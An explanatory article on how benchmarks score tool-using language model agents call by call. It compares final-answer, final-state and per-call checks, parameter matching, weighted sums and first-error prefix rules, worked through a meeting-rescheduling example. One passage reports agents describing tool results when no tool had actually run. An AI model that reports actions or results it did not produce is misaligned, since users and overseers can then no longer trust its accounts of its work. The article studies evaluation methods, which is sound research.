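# Step-by-step scoring of tool-using language model agents, with credit withheld after the first error

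## What a tool-using agent does and what a scorer can see

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling external tools, which are functions that search a database, read a calendar, run code or send a message. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The simplest method checks how each task ended. Step-by-step scoring grades each tool call, and some versions give no credit after the first wrong call.

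An agent starts with a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting language models to outside systems, specifies that each tool has a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's parameters, their types (such as text or number) and which ones a call must include. The specification's example weather tool has a single required parameter, a location, which must be text.

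A tool call is a request to run one of the functions available to the agent. It consists of the tool's name and the parameters, for instance `get_weather` with the location "New York". The language model only writes the request. Other software runs it and returns a result, in this case the temperature and sky conditions. The model reads the result, then writes either another call or a final answer to the user.

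Calls can fail in two ways under this protocol. If the tool does not exist or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error. If the request is well formed but the tool cannot carry it out, for example because a departure date is in the past, the server returns a result with an error flag and an explanation, and the agent can correct the parameters and try again. Neither mechanism catches a value that is valid but wrong. If the user wanted the weather in London and the agent requests it for Manchester, the call executes normally.

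In longer tasks the calls depend on one another, often through identifiers. The Model Context Protocol page gives the example of a shopping basket. The first call creates the basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. The server stores the basket's contents, but the model has to include the identifier in every later call that adds an item.

*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for analysing satellite data, defines the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a history $m_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation (mostly a tool's result) and each $a$ is an action (a tool call). The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on $g$ and $m_t$. A misleading result from the second step is therefore still in the history when the model chooses its tenth action.

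The trajectory is the full sequence of tool calls and results in one attempt at a task. Many benchmarks also include a reference trajectory for each task, a sequence of calls that the benchmark's developers wrote or checked as a correct solution. For the Earth-Agent benchmark, twelve specialists in remote sensing, Earth science and computing prepared 248 tasks with step-by-step solutions that average 5.4 steps.

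The environment is whatever the tools can read or change. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines its state at a given step as the joint state of all the tools, including calendar entries, mailbox messages and files on disk. Some tool calls only read this state, while others write to it. The agent's task is to get from an initial state to one of a set of acceptable final states without damaging existing data. In *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the state is five databases. One is a calendar of 300 events, each with an identifier, a name, a participant's email address, a start time and a duration.

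### Moving a meeting

For example, suppose an assistant has access to a calendar, an address book and a mailbox. Its user wants to move a meeting with Dana to the first free slot in the week of 9 March and send her the new invitation. The reference trajectory has five calls. `search_contacts` takes Dana's name and returns a contact identifier. `list_events` takes that identifier and returns the meeting's event identifier. `find_free_slot` takes a week and returns its earliest free slot, `move_event` moves the meeting to that slot, and `send_invite` sends Dana the new invitation.

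| Call | Reference trajectory | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_contacts(name)` | `search_contacts(name)` | `list_calendars()` |
| 2 | `list_events(contact_id)` | `list_events(contact_id)` | `search_contacts(name)` |
| 3 | `find_free_slot(9 March)` | `find_free_slot(16 March)` | `list_events(contact_id)` |
| 4 | `move_event(event_id, 10 March 14:00)` | `move_event(event_id, 17 March 10:00)` | `find_free_slot(9 March)` |
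| 5 | `send_invite(event_id)` | `send_invite(event_id)` | `move_event(event_id, 10 March 14:00)` |
| 6 | | | `send_invite(event_id)` |

In run A, the agent enters the wrong week in its third call. The tool finds a free slot in that week, the agent moves the meeting there, and the invitation goes out. Every call executes. The agent then tells the user that the meeting with Dana is now on Tuesday at 10:00 and that she has the new invitation. Both statements sound fine and are true, but the meeting is in the wrong week.

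In run B the agent first lists the user's calendars, which is unnecessary but changes no data. It then makes all five reference calls with the right parameters, and the meeting ends up on 10 March at 14:00.

### The final answer, the final state and the calls

A scorer, whether a person or a program, has three kinds of evidence to work with.

The final answer is the easiest to check. Final-answer accuracy is the share of tasks whose last answer is right, however the agent reached it. This suits questions with a definite answer, such as a temperature or a price. When the task is to do something, the final answer is only the agent's own report of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A scorer that checks only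 the final answer would pass run B, and probably run A too, unless it has the correct slot and requires a full date.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) deliberately produced runs much like run A. Seven models attempted the same tasks twice with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one attempt, Gurram's software replaced a parameter in the first call with a wrong value that the schema allowed, such as a different city or a date 180 days off. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, a checker that examined the calls, the parameters, the resulting state and the values in the answer found errors in 52.4% of the unaltered runs and 74.5% of the altered ones. When three language models judged the final answers by majority vote, the measured error rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Under a crude text-matching rule,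 it fell by 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference text.

The judges missed these errors partly because the reference texts described the task ("Event deleted") and did not contain the correct values. Judges given the right date would presumably have caught more. But a final answer can also describe events that never happened. In the same experiments, some agents reported tool results when no tool had run. This happened in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and Gurram treats the count as a lower bound. The main cause was the test software, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in a single output and then never ran the call.

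Checking the final answer can also fail an agent that did the task correctly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92. In one case, a user cancelled two flight reservations and wanted to know the cost of the remaining ones. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and correctly answered $708. The benchmark marked the run as a failure because it searched the answer for "1628", a total that wrongly included the cancelled flights.

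A final-state check tests whether the environment ends in the correct state, regardless of what the agent wrote. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version: the benchmark runs the reference trajectory to obtain a target state, and an agent solves the task if its run ends in an equivalent state. Many different trajectories can therefore pass. Run B passes because listing the calendars changed no data. Run A fails because the meeting is in the wrong week.

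This verdict is right for both runs and is enough for many purposes. Styles and colleagues chose this kind of check because comparing calls can penalize an agent unfairly. In their example, an agent tries to create a task on a board named "Front End", learns from the tool that the board is named "Front end", and repeats the call with the correct spelling. The database ends up correct even though the first call failed.

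But a final-state check does not show where run A went wrong. The run would also have failed if the agent had found the right slot and then failed to move the meeting, or if it had made no calls at all. Doing nothing can even pass when the expected state is the same as the initial one. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a user who wanted to return two orders. The agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool, the database stayed as it was, and the benchmark recorded a success. How much the check catches also depends on its design. If the extra call in run B had created a stray calendar entry, comparing the whole database would have caught it, but checking only Dana's meeting would not. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), benchmarks often pass a run that completes the request even if the agent made other changes along the way.

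The calls are the third kind of evidence, and the only one that can locate the mistake in run A. A scorer can find the wrong week by comparing the third call with the user's request or the reference trajectory, but not by checking only that each call fits its schema and executes, because all five calls do. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) separately assess whether the agent needed a tool at all, whether it picked the right one, and whether it supplied the right parameters. A step-by-step scorer has to turn questions like these into a test for a correct step, which usually requires the right tool, the right parameters and successful execution.

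Run B contains all five reference calls, in order and with the right parameters, but each comes one place later than in the reference. A scorer that compares the two lists position by position therefore finds a mismatch at the first call, even though the run did everything the user wanted. Anthropic warns against checking for an exact sequence of calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not anticipate.

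### Why long tasks raised the question of partial credit

A pass-or-fail score loses little information when a task takes a single call, but a good deal when it takes many. If an agent gets each call right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a five-call task without an error about 59% of the time and a thirty-call task about 4% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, as run A shows, but Xu's survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also describes small errors as compounding over long tasks. On a hard enough benchmark, most agents therefore score close to zero. Mohammadi and colleagues note that success rates, though still the predominant measure, give limited insight into failures in this situation.

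Two failures can also differ greatly in how much the agent got done. Anthropic recommends partial credit so that, for example, a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. The original OSWorld benchmark scored each computer task as a pass or a fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues that, on a long task, this gives an agent that finishes nearly everything and skips only the last check the same score as one that gets nowhere. The new version has about 27 checkpoints per task.

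Most of these schemes award credit for results. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea to benchmarks such as AgentBoard, which measured the rate of progress towards subgoals specified by hand. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives each of its 46 tasks a small set of subtasks with scores between 0 and 1. *OSWorld 2.0* tests the final state against all its checkpoints in no fixed order, so an agent can take any valid route. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) measures the share of verified subgoals after every step. An agent can therefore lose credit by overwriting something it had got right.

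Subgoals show how much an agent achieved, but a checklist for the final state does not show which call went wrong. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefix Executability* that an agent can make an invalid call, repair the damage later and still reach the desired final state, which hides where the run first broke down. Finding that point requires credit for individual calls, which raises the question of whether a sensible call after an error should earn credit. In run A, the agent's last two calls were sensible given the slot it had received, but they put the meeting in the wrong week and sent Dana an invitation to it. A scorer that judges each call separately might credit one or both, while a rule that stops at the first error credits neither.

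## Correct tool, correct parameters, successful execution

A scorer can test whether the agent chose the right tool for a single call, whether it gave that tool the right parameters, and whether the call executed, meaning that the tool ran and returned a result without an error. The same call can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the meeting task, the third call of the reference trajectory is `find_free_slot(9 March)`. The table shows five things that can happen at that point.

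| Call | What happens | Right tool | Right parameters | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_free_slot(9 March)` | Returns 10 March 14:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `find_free_slot(16 March)` | Returns a slot in the wrong week | Yes | No | Yes |
| `find_free_slot(03/09)` | The calendar reads this as 3 September | Yes | No | Yes |
| `list_events(contact_id)` | Returns Dana's meetings, not a free slot | No | Nothing to compare with | Yes |
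| `find_free_slot(9 March)` | The calendar service is down | Yes | Yes | No |

The call with 16 March, the mistake in run A, uses the right tool with a wrong value. The mistake in the call with 03/09 is harder to catch because the value fits the schema and looks right. Americans write 9 March this way, but a calendar that puts the day first parses it as 3 September. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), whose system *Agent Seer* generates test tasks from tool descriptions, found a similar problem in a set of tools for the version-control program Git. Seven of the tools have a parameter called `ref`, which sets the point where a history begins in one tool, the version to compare against in another, and the object to display in a third.

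The call to `list_events` executes successfully, but it returns a list of meetings when the agent needed a free slot. The parameter test can't be applied either. The contact identifier is a correct value for `list_events`, but the reference trajectory has no such call at this point to compare it with.

Successful execution is therefore weak evidence that a call was correct. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 655 tasks in a working radiology viewer. In one type of task, the agent had to find a nodule on a chest scan and outline it. Drawing the outline in the wrong place is still a valid call, and every model scored at least 89% on execution but between 0 and 25% on the outlines themselves. When a simulated detector supplied the nodule's location, the outlines scored between 69 and 100%. The models could operate the drawing tools but could not work out the right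 coordinates from the images.

Failed execution is also weak evidence of a mistake, because the service may be down. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the opposite problem, in which a buggy calculator can return a wrong number and report success. Its method has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each call and instructs it to judge independently of the tool's success flag. The first two questions cover the choice and timing of the tool, the next four the parameters, and the last four the response. Six yeses followed by four noes indicate a sound call to a faulty tool. The call with 16 March would fail two questions: whether the value matches the context, and whether the response helps with the task.

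Whether an outage should count against the agent depends on the purpose of the score. Outages should count when an operator wants to know how often the whole system works, but a benchmark that compares language models should exclude them so that its scores don't partly measure server reliability.

### T-Eval and the move to complete runs

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test the parts of tool use separately. It tests six abilities: planning the calls, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, writing the request in the required format, and reviewing the tool's response. Its 23,305 test cases come from 553 solutions that people had checked.

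Most of these cases start in the middle of a task. To test tool choice, the researchers gave the model the user's request and the correct solution up to some step, then asked it to name the next tool. The model scored 1 if the name matched the reference and 0 otherwise. To test parameters in the easier version of the benchmark, they also gave the model the correct tool. An early mistake therefore could not lower a later score. The models did not call live tools in these tests, so outages could not affect the results.

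This separation exposed specific weaknesses. When models could write parameters as plain text, the open model Qwen-72B scored 84.5 and GPT-4 scored 83.2. When they had to use JSON, a structured data format that software can read, Qwen-72B fell to 66.1 and GPT-4 rose to 88.3. Much of Qwen-72B's difficulty was evidently with the format. In the test of reviewing responses, models had to distinguish faulty calls from faulty tools by classifying each response as a success, an internal tool error, an input error, an irrelevant response or an impossible task. GPT-4 scored 94.5, and most open models scored between 40 and 65.

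The weakness of this design is that nobody corrects a real agent's history before each call. A model that does well on separate decisions may still fail most long tasks, because it must work with whatever its own earlier calls returned. Later benchmarks mostly let the agent attempt the whole task. Karumuri and colleagues describe a progression from single calls to multi-step tasks, then to conversations with simulated users and, more recently, to collections of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol.

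Complete runs are more realistic but harder to score. T-Eval's single-step tests compare each model response with a known reference step. In a complete run, the agent's third call may correspond to the second reference call, or to no reference call at all.

### Matching the calls, then counting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had to solve this matching problem at a large scale in *TerraBench*, a benchmark with 403 Earth science tasks, 77 tools and about 24,500 reference steps, or some 60 per task. Before scoring, their software aligns the agent's calls with the reference calls using dynamic programming, which finds the best matching of two lists by building on the best matchings of shorter lists.

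In its basic form the method works as follows. Let $A(i,j)$ be the largest number of matches between the agent's first $i$ calls and the first $j$ reference calls, keeping both in order. Let $m(i,j)$ be 1 if the agent's $i$-th call uses the same tool as the $j$-th reference call, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$A(i,j)=\max\{A(i-1,j),\; A(i,j-1),\; A(i-1,j-1)+m(i,j)\}.$$

The first option skips one of the agent's calls, the second skips a reference call, and the third pairs the two. The software fills in a table of these values, starting from empty lists, then traces back which pairs produced the best total. In run B, alignment skips the unnecessary `list_calendars` call and finds all five matches, whereas comparing by position finds none.

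With the pairs in place, the three tests become three ratios. Let $G$ be the set of valid reference calls, $P$ the agent's calls and $M$ the matched pairs. For each pair, let $k$ be the share of parameter names that match and $v$ the share of values that match. A version of the TerraBench measures is then

$$\text{tool accuracy}=\frac{|M|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{parameter accuracy}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{M}\frac{k+v}{2}$$

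$$\text{execution success}=\frac{|P_{\text{success}}|}{|P|}$$

Run A has a tool accuracy of 1 because it uses the same five tools as the reference in the same order. Its execution success is also 1. All the parameter names match. The values match fully in three calls, not at all in `find_free_slot`, and by half in `move_event`, which has the right event but the wrong time. The average value match is 0.7, so the parameter accuracy is 0.85. `move_event` loses credit even though it uses the slot that the previous call returned.

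Each ratio has a different denominator. Tool accuracy divides by the reference calls, so an agent loses credit for calls it never makes. Execution success divides by the agent's own calls. Parameter accuracy covers only matched pairs, so an agent that makes one perfect call and stops has a parameter accuracy of 1. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 had the highest parameter accuracy of all the models, at 54.1%, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 52.3%. But GPT-5.4 matched only 23.9% of the reference calls, against 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so parameter accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of which model uses the tools better.

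TerraBench's tool accuracy also counts a pair of tools as matched if they belong to the same group. This avoids penalizing an agent for choosing a different tool that can do the same job. But if `list_events` and `find_free_slot` both belonged to a group of calendar tools, the wrong tool in the table above would count as a match.

The names of measures can also be misleading. Maksudov and colleagues use "tool-call accuracy" for the share of calls that returned success, which is the execution test. They score the choice of tools separately, under planning, by comparing how often each tool appears in the run and in the reference, regardless of order. They compute $F_1$, which is twice the number of shared calls divided by the combined length of the two lists. They then subtract 0.05 for each call beyond the reference length, up to a total of 0.30. Run B has six calls and the reference has five,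 all of which are shared. The one extra call is harmless, but it lowers Run B's planning score to $10/11-0.05$, or about 0.86, although its TerraBench tool accuracy is 1.

### Comparing parameters

Parameter values are harder to compare than tool names. The four main methods scorers use can give different results for the same call.

The strictest check requires a tool call to match the reference exactly. The benchmark API-Bank applies this check to the tool name and parameter values, as Wang and colleagues explain. The third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard parses each call into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, so that differences such as spacing do not matter. It also runs the calls to check that they produce the right result.

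A milder method gives credit for each parameter separately. In T-Eval's test of request writing, Chen and colleagues award 0.5 for a request in the correct format and add 0.5 times the share of parameters that match. A correctly formatted request with no matching parameters therefore receives half the points. This is reasonable for testing formatting but far too generous for testing whether a call is correct.

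For numbers, a scorer can allow a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues do this for final answers, though not for the parameters of calls. If $y$ is the correct value, the permitted error is

$$\lambda=\max(\tau_{\text{abs}},\;\tau_{\text{rel}}|y|,\;f),$$

where $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ is an absolute tolerance, $\tau_{\text{rel}}$ a relative one and $f$ a minimum for that field. Suppose the correct value is 200, the absolute tolerance is 5, the relative tolerance is 2% and the minimum is 1. The permitted error is then 5, so 204 passes and 210 fails. A second, softer score gives full credit within the tolerance and halves it for each further tolerance-width of error, so 210 would get 0.5. The same formula would suit parameters such as coordinates or temperatures.

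The last method compares meanings. T-Eval does this with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Agent Seer uses a language model to judge whether the parameter values are correct, given the user's request and the results of earlier calls. The language model can recognize that two differently written dates are the same, but its judgments may be wrong.

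The fourth call in the meeting task shows how much the results of these methods can differ. The reference call is `move_event(event_id, 10 March 14:00)`. Every call in the table below has the right event identifier, and only the time differs. The tolerance is ten minutes, applied after converting the times to a common format. The last column gives the verdict of a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Time in the agent's call | Exact equality | Share of parameters equal | Share equal, with tolerance | Same meaning |
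|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-03-10T14:00 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 March 14:05 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 March 14:00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first of these calls is correct, and the last puts the meeting in the wrong week. Both fail under exact equality, and both get half credit when each parameter is scored separately. The tolerance separates them but also accepts a meeting that starts five minutes late. Text similarity could even give the wrong week a higher score, since "17 March 14:00" looks much more like the reference than "2026-03-10T14:00" does.

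The scorer can avoid much of the disagreement over parameters by first converting dates, units and similar values to a standard form. How it should then compare them depends on the parameter. Identifiers have to match exactly, because one wrong character can point to somebody else's calendar. Measured quantities should match within a tolerance, and free-text messages should match in meaning.

Optional parameters cause a further problem. Karumuri and colleagues give the example of the `set` command in Redis, a program for storing data. The command takes a name, a value and an optional expiry time. When a task implied that the data should expire, the language model writing the calls often left out the expiry time. A scorer that checks only the parameters present would miss this mistake, because those parameters were correct. Requiring an exact match with the reference call would catch the omission,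 but it would also penalize an agent for stating a default value that the reference leaves out, even though the two calls do the same thing.

Getting this comparison right matters because most mistakes are in the values. In the same work, a wrong value was the main fault in 223 of the 391 scored records, while a wrong parameter name was the main fault in only 11. These figures come from calls that a language model wrote for test tasks, not from agents in use. But Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness in agents, where 69.5% to 96.8% of failed tasks involved wrong parameter values, depending on the model.

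### Weighted sums and gates

A scorer can combine the results of the three tests in a weighted sum or use a gate, which requires the call to pass all of them. With a weighted sum, a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. With a gate, a call that fails one test also loses credit for others.

ABRA's execution score is a weighted sum:

$$E=0.40\,A_{\text{tool}}+0.20\,Q_{\text{param}}+0.25\,E_{\text{turn}}+0.15\,R_{\text{err}}$$

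Here $A_{\text{tool}}$ is the share of calls that returned success, and $Q_{\text{param}}$ is the quality of the parameters. $E_{\text{turn}}$ measures efficiency as the length of the reference trajectory divided by the number of turns the agent took, capped at 1. $R_{\text{err}}$ rewards an agent for changing its approach after a failed call instead of repeating the same call. Maksudov and colleagues give successful calls the largest weight because failed calls most directly lead to bad outcomes. They give parameters less weight because the schema already catches most type errors.

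Within the parameter test, Agent Seer makes some scores depend on others. A language model judge scores six aspects: whether all required parameters are present, whether their names, values, types and formats are correct, and whether there are any extra parameters that the tool does not accept. If a parameter name is wrong or a required parameter is missing, the judge must give near-zero scores for value, type and format. If a value is wrong, the judge must also lower the scores for type, format and extra parameters, on the reasoning that a correctly formatted date is useless if it is the wrong date.

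ABRA's formula applies to whole runs, but it also works for a run of one call, such as the earlier `find_free_slot(16 March)`. The call succeeds, takes one turn and leaves no error to recover from, so it gets full marks on everything except the parameters. If those score zero, the total is $0.40+0+0.25+0.15=0.80$. The total could well be higher, because ABRA's parameter check mainly tests whether values are plausible, for example whether an image number lies within the scan, and 16 March is a plausible date.

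Under Agent Seer's rules, the call gets full marks for completeness and names. If the judge applies the penalties in full, it gets zero for the other four aspects, so its parameter score is 2/6, or 0.33. Without the gate, it would lose only the points for the value and score 5/6, or 0.83. The gate affects only the parameter score, which Agent Seer averages with scores for whether a tool was needed and whether the right tool was chosen, both 1 here. Agent Seer leaves out the ordering score when there is only one call, so the final score is 0.78, almost the same as ABRA's.

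| Scoring rule | Score for `find_free_slot(16 March)` |
|---|---|
| Maksudov and colleagues, weighted sum | 0.80 |
| Karumuri and colleagues, parameters only | 0.33 |
| Karumuri and colleagues, after averaging | 0.78 |
| Tool, parameters and execution must all pass | 0 |

The effect is similar over a complete run. Nguyen and colleagues combine six measures, giving tool accuracy a weight of 0.30 and parameter accuracy a weight of 0.20. Run A scores 0.85 on parameters and full marks on everything else, so its combined score is 0.97. An agent with every parameter wrong could still reach 0.80.

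A similarity cut-off does not necessarily stop calls with the wrong parameters from matching. To compare plans in T-Eval, Chen and colleagues weight tool-name similarity at 0.75 and parameter similarity at 0.25, and treat two calls as a possible match if the total exceeds 0.7. Two calls to the same tool score 0.75 from the name alone, so their parameters cannot prevent a match unless the parameter similarity is clearly negative.

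A good defence of weighted sums is that they usually rank models or tools in much the same order as the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues changed their weights at random 1,000 times, by up to 0.10 each, and the rank correlation with the original ranking of models never fell below 0.982. That experiment compared weighted sums only with one another. Karumuri and colleagues replaced the average of their four main scores with the lowest of the four, which is much closer to a gate. The overall score fell from 0.911 to 0.781, but only the second and third of the seven sets of tools changed places. Someone who only wants to know which of several models is best may not need to worry much about which scoring method to use.

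A gate correctly fails the wrong-week call, but it also makes any weakness in the parameter comparison more serious. If the scorer requires exact equality, the correct call with 2026-03-10T14:00 gets zero, the same score as a call to the wrong tool. An outage would also fail a faultless call unless the scorer excludes outages or runs the task again.

A rule that stops giving credit at the first error needs a yes-or-no judgment on every call, so it has to use either a gate or a cut-off on a combined score. With ABRA's weights and a cut-off of 0.75, the call for the wrong week would count as correct, and the scorer would look for the first error later in the run.

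## The rule that stops credit at the first error

Once a scorer has judged each call correct or incorrect, it has to combine the judgments into one score for the run. Suppose a task has $m$ steps, and let $c_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The simplest score is the step average, the share of steps that are correct regardless of their position. The strictest is the all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

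A first-error rule falls in between. It gives credit for the steps before the first error and for nothing after it. Those steps form a prefix of the run, meaning its first few steps, and their share of the total is the prefix score. If there are $L$ of them, the three scores are

$$\text{step average}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i,\qquad \text{prefix score}=\frac{L}{m},\qquad \text{all-or-nothing}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i.$$

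An agent that gets only the third of five steps wrong has a step average of 0.8, a prefix score of 0.4 and an all-or-nothing score of 0.

When both scores use the same judgments of each step, the prefix score can never exceed the step average, because every step it credits is also credited in the average. The difference between them is the share of steps that were correct but came after the first error. In this example it is 0.4, for the fourth and fifth steps. Readers who have both scores can therefore calculate how much credit the first-error rule withheld.

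### Four ways to compare a run with its reference

The Earth-Agent benchmark uses two first-error rules and two measures that are more lenient. Feng and colleagues define all four by comparing the agent's calls with a reference trajectory. Let $t^*_1,\dots,t^*_m$ be the tools in the reference, in order, and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tools the agent called.

Tools-Any-Order is the share of the reference tools that the agent used at least once:

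$$\frac{|\text{Set}(t^*)\cap \text{Set}(t)|}{|\text{Set}(t^*)|}$$

Here $\text{Set}$ removes duplicates, so a single call to a tool is enough even if the reference calls it ten times.

Tools-In-Order requires the right order but allows other calls in between. It equals $k^*/m$, where

$$k^*=\max\{k:\ \exists\ 1\le j_1<\dots<j_k\le n\ \text{ with }\ t_{j_i}=t^*_i\ \text{ for all } i\le k\}.$$

In words, $k^*$ is the largest number for which the first $k^*$ reference tools all appear in the agent's run in the right order.

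Tool-Exact-Match is a prefix score for tool names. It compares the two lists position by position and stops at the first difference:

$$\frac{1}{m}\max\{\ell\le \min(m,n):\ t_i=t^*_i\ \text{ for all } i\le \ell\}$$

Parameter Accuracy uses the same formula but requires both $t_i=t^*_i$ and $x_i=x^*_i$ at every position up to $\ell$, where $x_i$ and $x^*_i$ are the parameters of the two calls. None of the four measures tests whether the calls executed.

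The table shows these measures for the two runs from the meeting task, along with the step average and the all-or-nothing score. In run A, the agent looked for a free slot in the wrong week. In run B, it listed the user's calendars first, then did everything right.

| Rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools-Any-Order | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Tools-In-Order | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Tool-Exact-Match | 5/5 | 0/5 |
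| Parameter Accuracy | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Step average, literal match by position | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Step average, calls aligned and consequential errors forgiven | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| All-or-nothing, whole sequences compared | 0 | 0 |

Run A has two possible step averages because of its fourth call, `move_event`. The call has the wrong time because the agent used the slot that the third call returned. This is a consequential error, a step that is wrong only because it correctly uses a wrong result from an earlier one. A literal comparison with the reference marks the call wrong and gives 3/5, while a scorer that gives credit for consequential errors gives 4/5. The prefix score is the same in both cases because it stops at the third call.

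Both prefix measures rank the failed run A above the successful run B. Run A gets full marks on Tool-Exact-Match because the formula ignores parameters.

In Earth-Agent, a Tool-Exact-Match score of 45% means that the correct prefix covered 45% of the reference on average. The name makes the score easy to misread as the percentage of runs that were identical to their references. A score of 45% could mean that 45% of the runs matched completely and the rest failed on the first call, or that every run went wrong a little before halfway.

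"Parameter accuracy" also has more than one meaning. Run A scores 0.85 under TerraBench's formula, which averages over matched calls, but 0.40 under Earth-Agent's, which is a prefix score.

The three ordered measures are Tools-In-Order, Tool-Exact-Match and Parameter Accuracy. Each includes the condition of the one before it, so a run can't score higher on a later measure than on an earlier one. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, scored 62.7%, 48.5% and 30.8%, in that order, when it had to plan its own steps.

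Part of the last drop may come from harmless differences. Several of Earth-Agent's tools take a file path as a parameter, which specifies where to save the result. If an agent computes the right vegetation map but saves it under a different name from the reference, its parameters don't match. Unless the scoring software adjusts for file names, the agent loses credit for that call and all the calls after it. Strict comparison of parameters therefore lowers scores much more under a first-error rule than in a step average, where one mismatch loses credit for only one step.

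### When a reference call is missing

The Tools-In-Order formula allows any number of extra calls, but it requires the first $k$ reference tools to be present with none skipped. If the agent never calls the first reference tool, $k^*$ is 0, however well the rest of the run matches. Read literally, the formula is therefore also a first-error rule, in which the only error is a missing tool.

Suppose the agent already has Dana's contact identifier from earlier in the conversation, so it skips `search_contacts` and makes the other four calls correctly. Tools-Any-Order gives it 4/5 and Tools-In-Order gives it 0/5.

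In *RS-Claw*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same benchmark to test an agent that loads tool descriptions gradually instead of all at once. They describe Tools-In-Order as a procedure that takes the reference tools one at a time and matches each to its earliest remaining occurrence in the agent's run. This scan is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a match. They don't specify what happens when a reference tool is missing from the run. If the scan stops there, the result is the same as with Feng and colleagues' formula. If it skips the missing tool and continues, the score can be much higher.

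The table compares both versions with the alignment method from TerraBench, which finds the best overall matching.

| Agent's run | Scan stops at a missing tool | Scan skips a missing tool | Best alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out `search_contacts` | 0/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Leaves out `move_event` | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Calls `search_contacts` last | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

In the third row, the agent looks Dana up only at the end, perhaps to confirm her address. The greedy scan matches `search_contacts` to this final call, so no later calls remain to match the other four tools. Alignment skips that match and keeps the others.

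Which agent scores higher also depends on the measure. With Qwen3-32b planning its own steps, Liu and colleagues' agent scored higher than the original Earth-Agent on Tools-In-Order (32.1% vs. 22.1%) and final answers (33.1% vs. 20.6%), but lower on Tool-Exact-Match (6.1% vs. 9.7%). An average matching prefix of 6% suggests that most of its runs differed from the reference on the first call. If the Tools-In-Order scan stops at a missing tool, the usual cause must have been an extra call at the start, because a missing first tool would have given those runs a Tools-In-Order score of 0. If the scan skips missing tools, the agent may often have left out the first reference call instead.

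A run can get a perfect score on Tools-In-Order even if its answer is wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the task was to compute land temperatures from satellite data and find the share of the area above 305 kelvin. Two versions of the agent scored 1.00. One ran the last calculation on the temperature map and got the correct answer, 63.17%. The other also made the map and called all the right tools in the right order, with a long detour through similar tools, but it ran the last calculation on a raw input file and got 47.04%.

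Repeated calls cause a similar problem. In another case, the agent had to estimate the average water vapour over a region for July 2020. One version computed it for three dates and averaged them, which gave the correct answer, 11.391. The other computed it for only one date and reported that value, 9.615, as the monthly average. Both scored 0.67 on Tools-Any-Order and on Tools-In-Order.

A scorer can catch missing repetitions by counting how often a run uses each tool. *EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for satellite data, has a measure called Tool-any that passes a run only if it contains every reference tool at least as often as the reference does. Tool-any gives no partial credit, so the run without `search_contacts` scores 0 on it but 4/5 on Tools-Any-Order. This is partly why the two benchmarks' any-order scores aren't comparable.

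### Extra calls and the denominator

In both of Earth-Agent's prefix measures, the penalty for an extra call depends on where it comes. In the meeting task, an extra call at the start removes the whole score, as in run B. An extra call after the second call removes three fifths of it, and one after the last call removes nothing. An agent could therefore make the five reference calls, then delete the meeting, and still get full marks on all four step measures.

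Feng and colleagues measure extra calls separately, by dividing the number of calls the agent made by the number in the reference. They call this ratio efficiency, although a higher value means more calls. Run B has an efficiency of 1.2. Values well below 1 are usually bad too, because the agent made far fewer calls than the experts needed.

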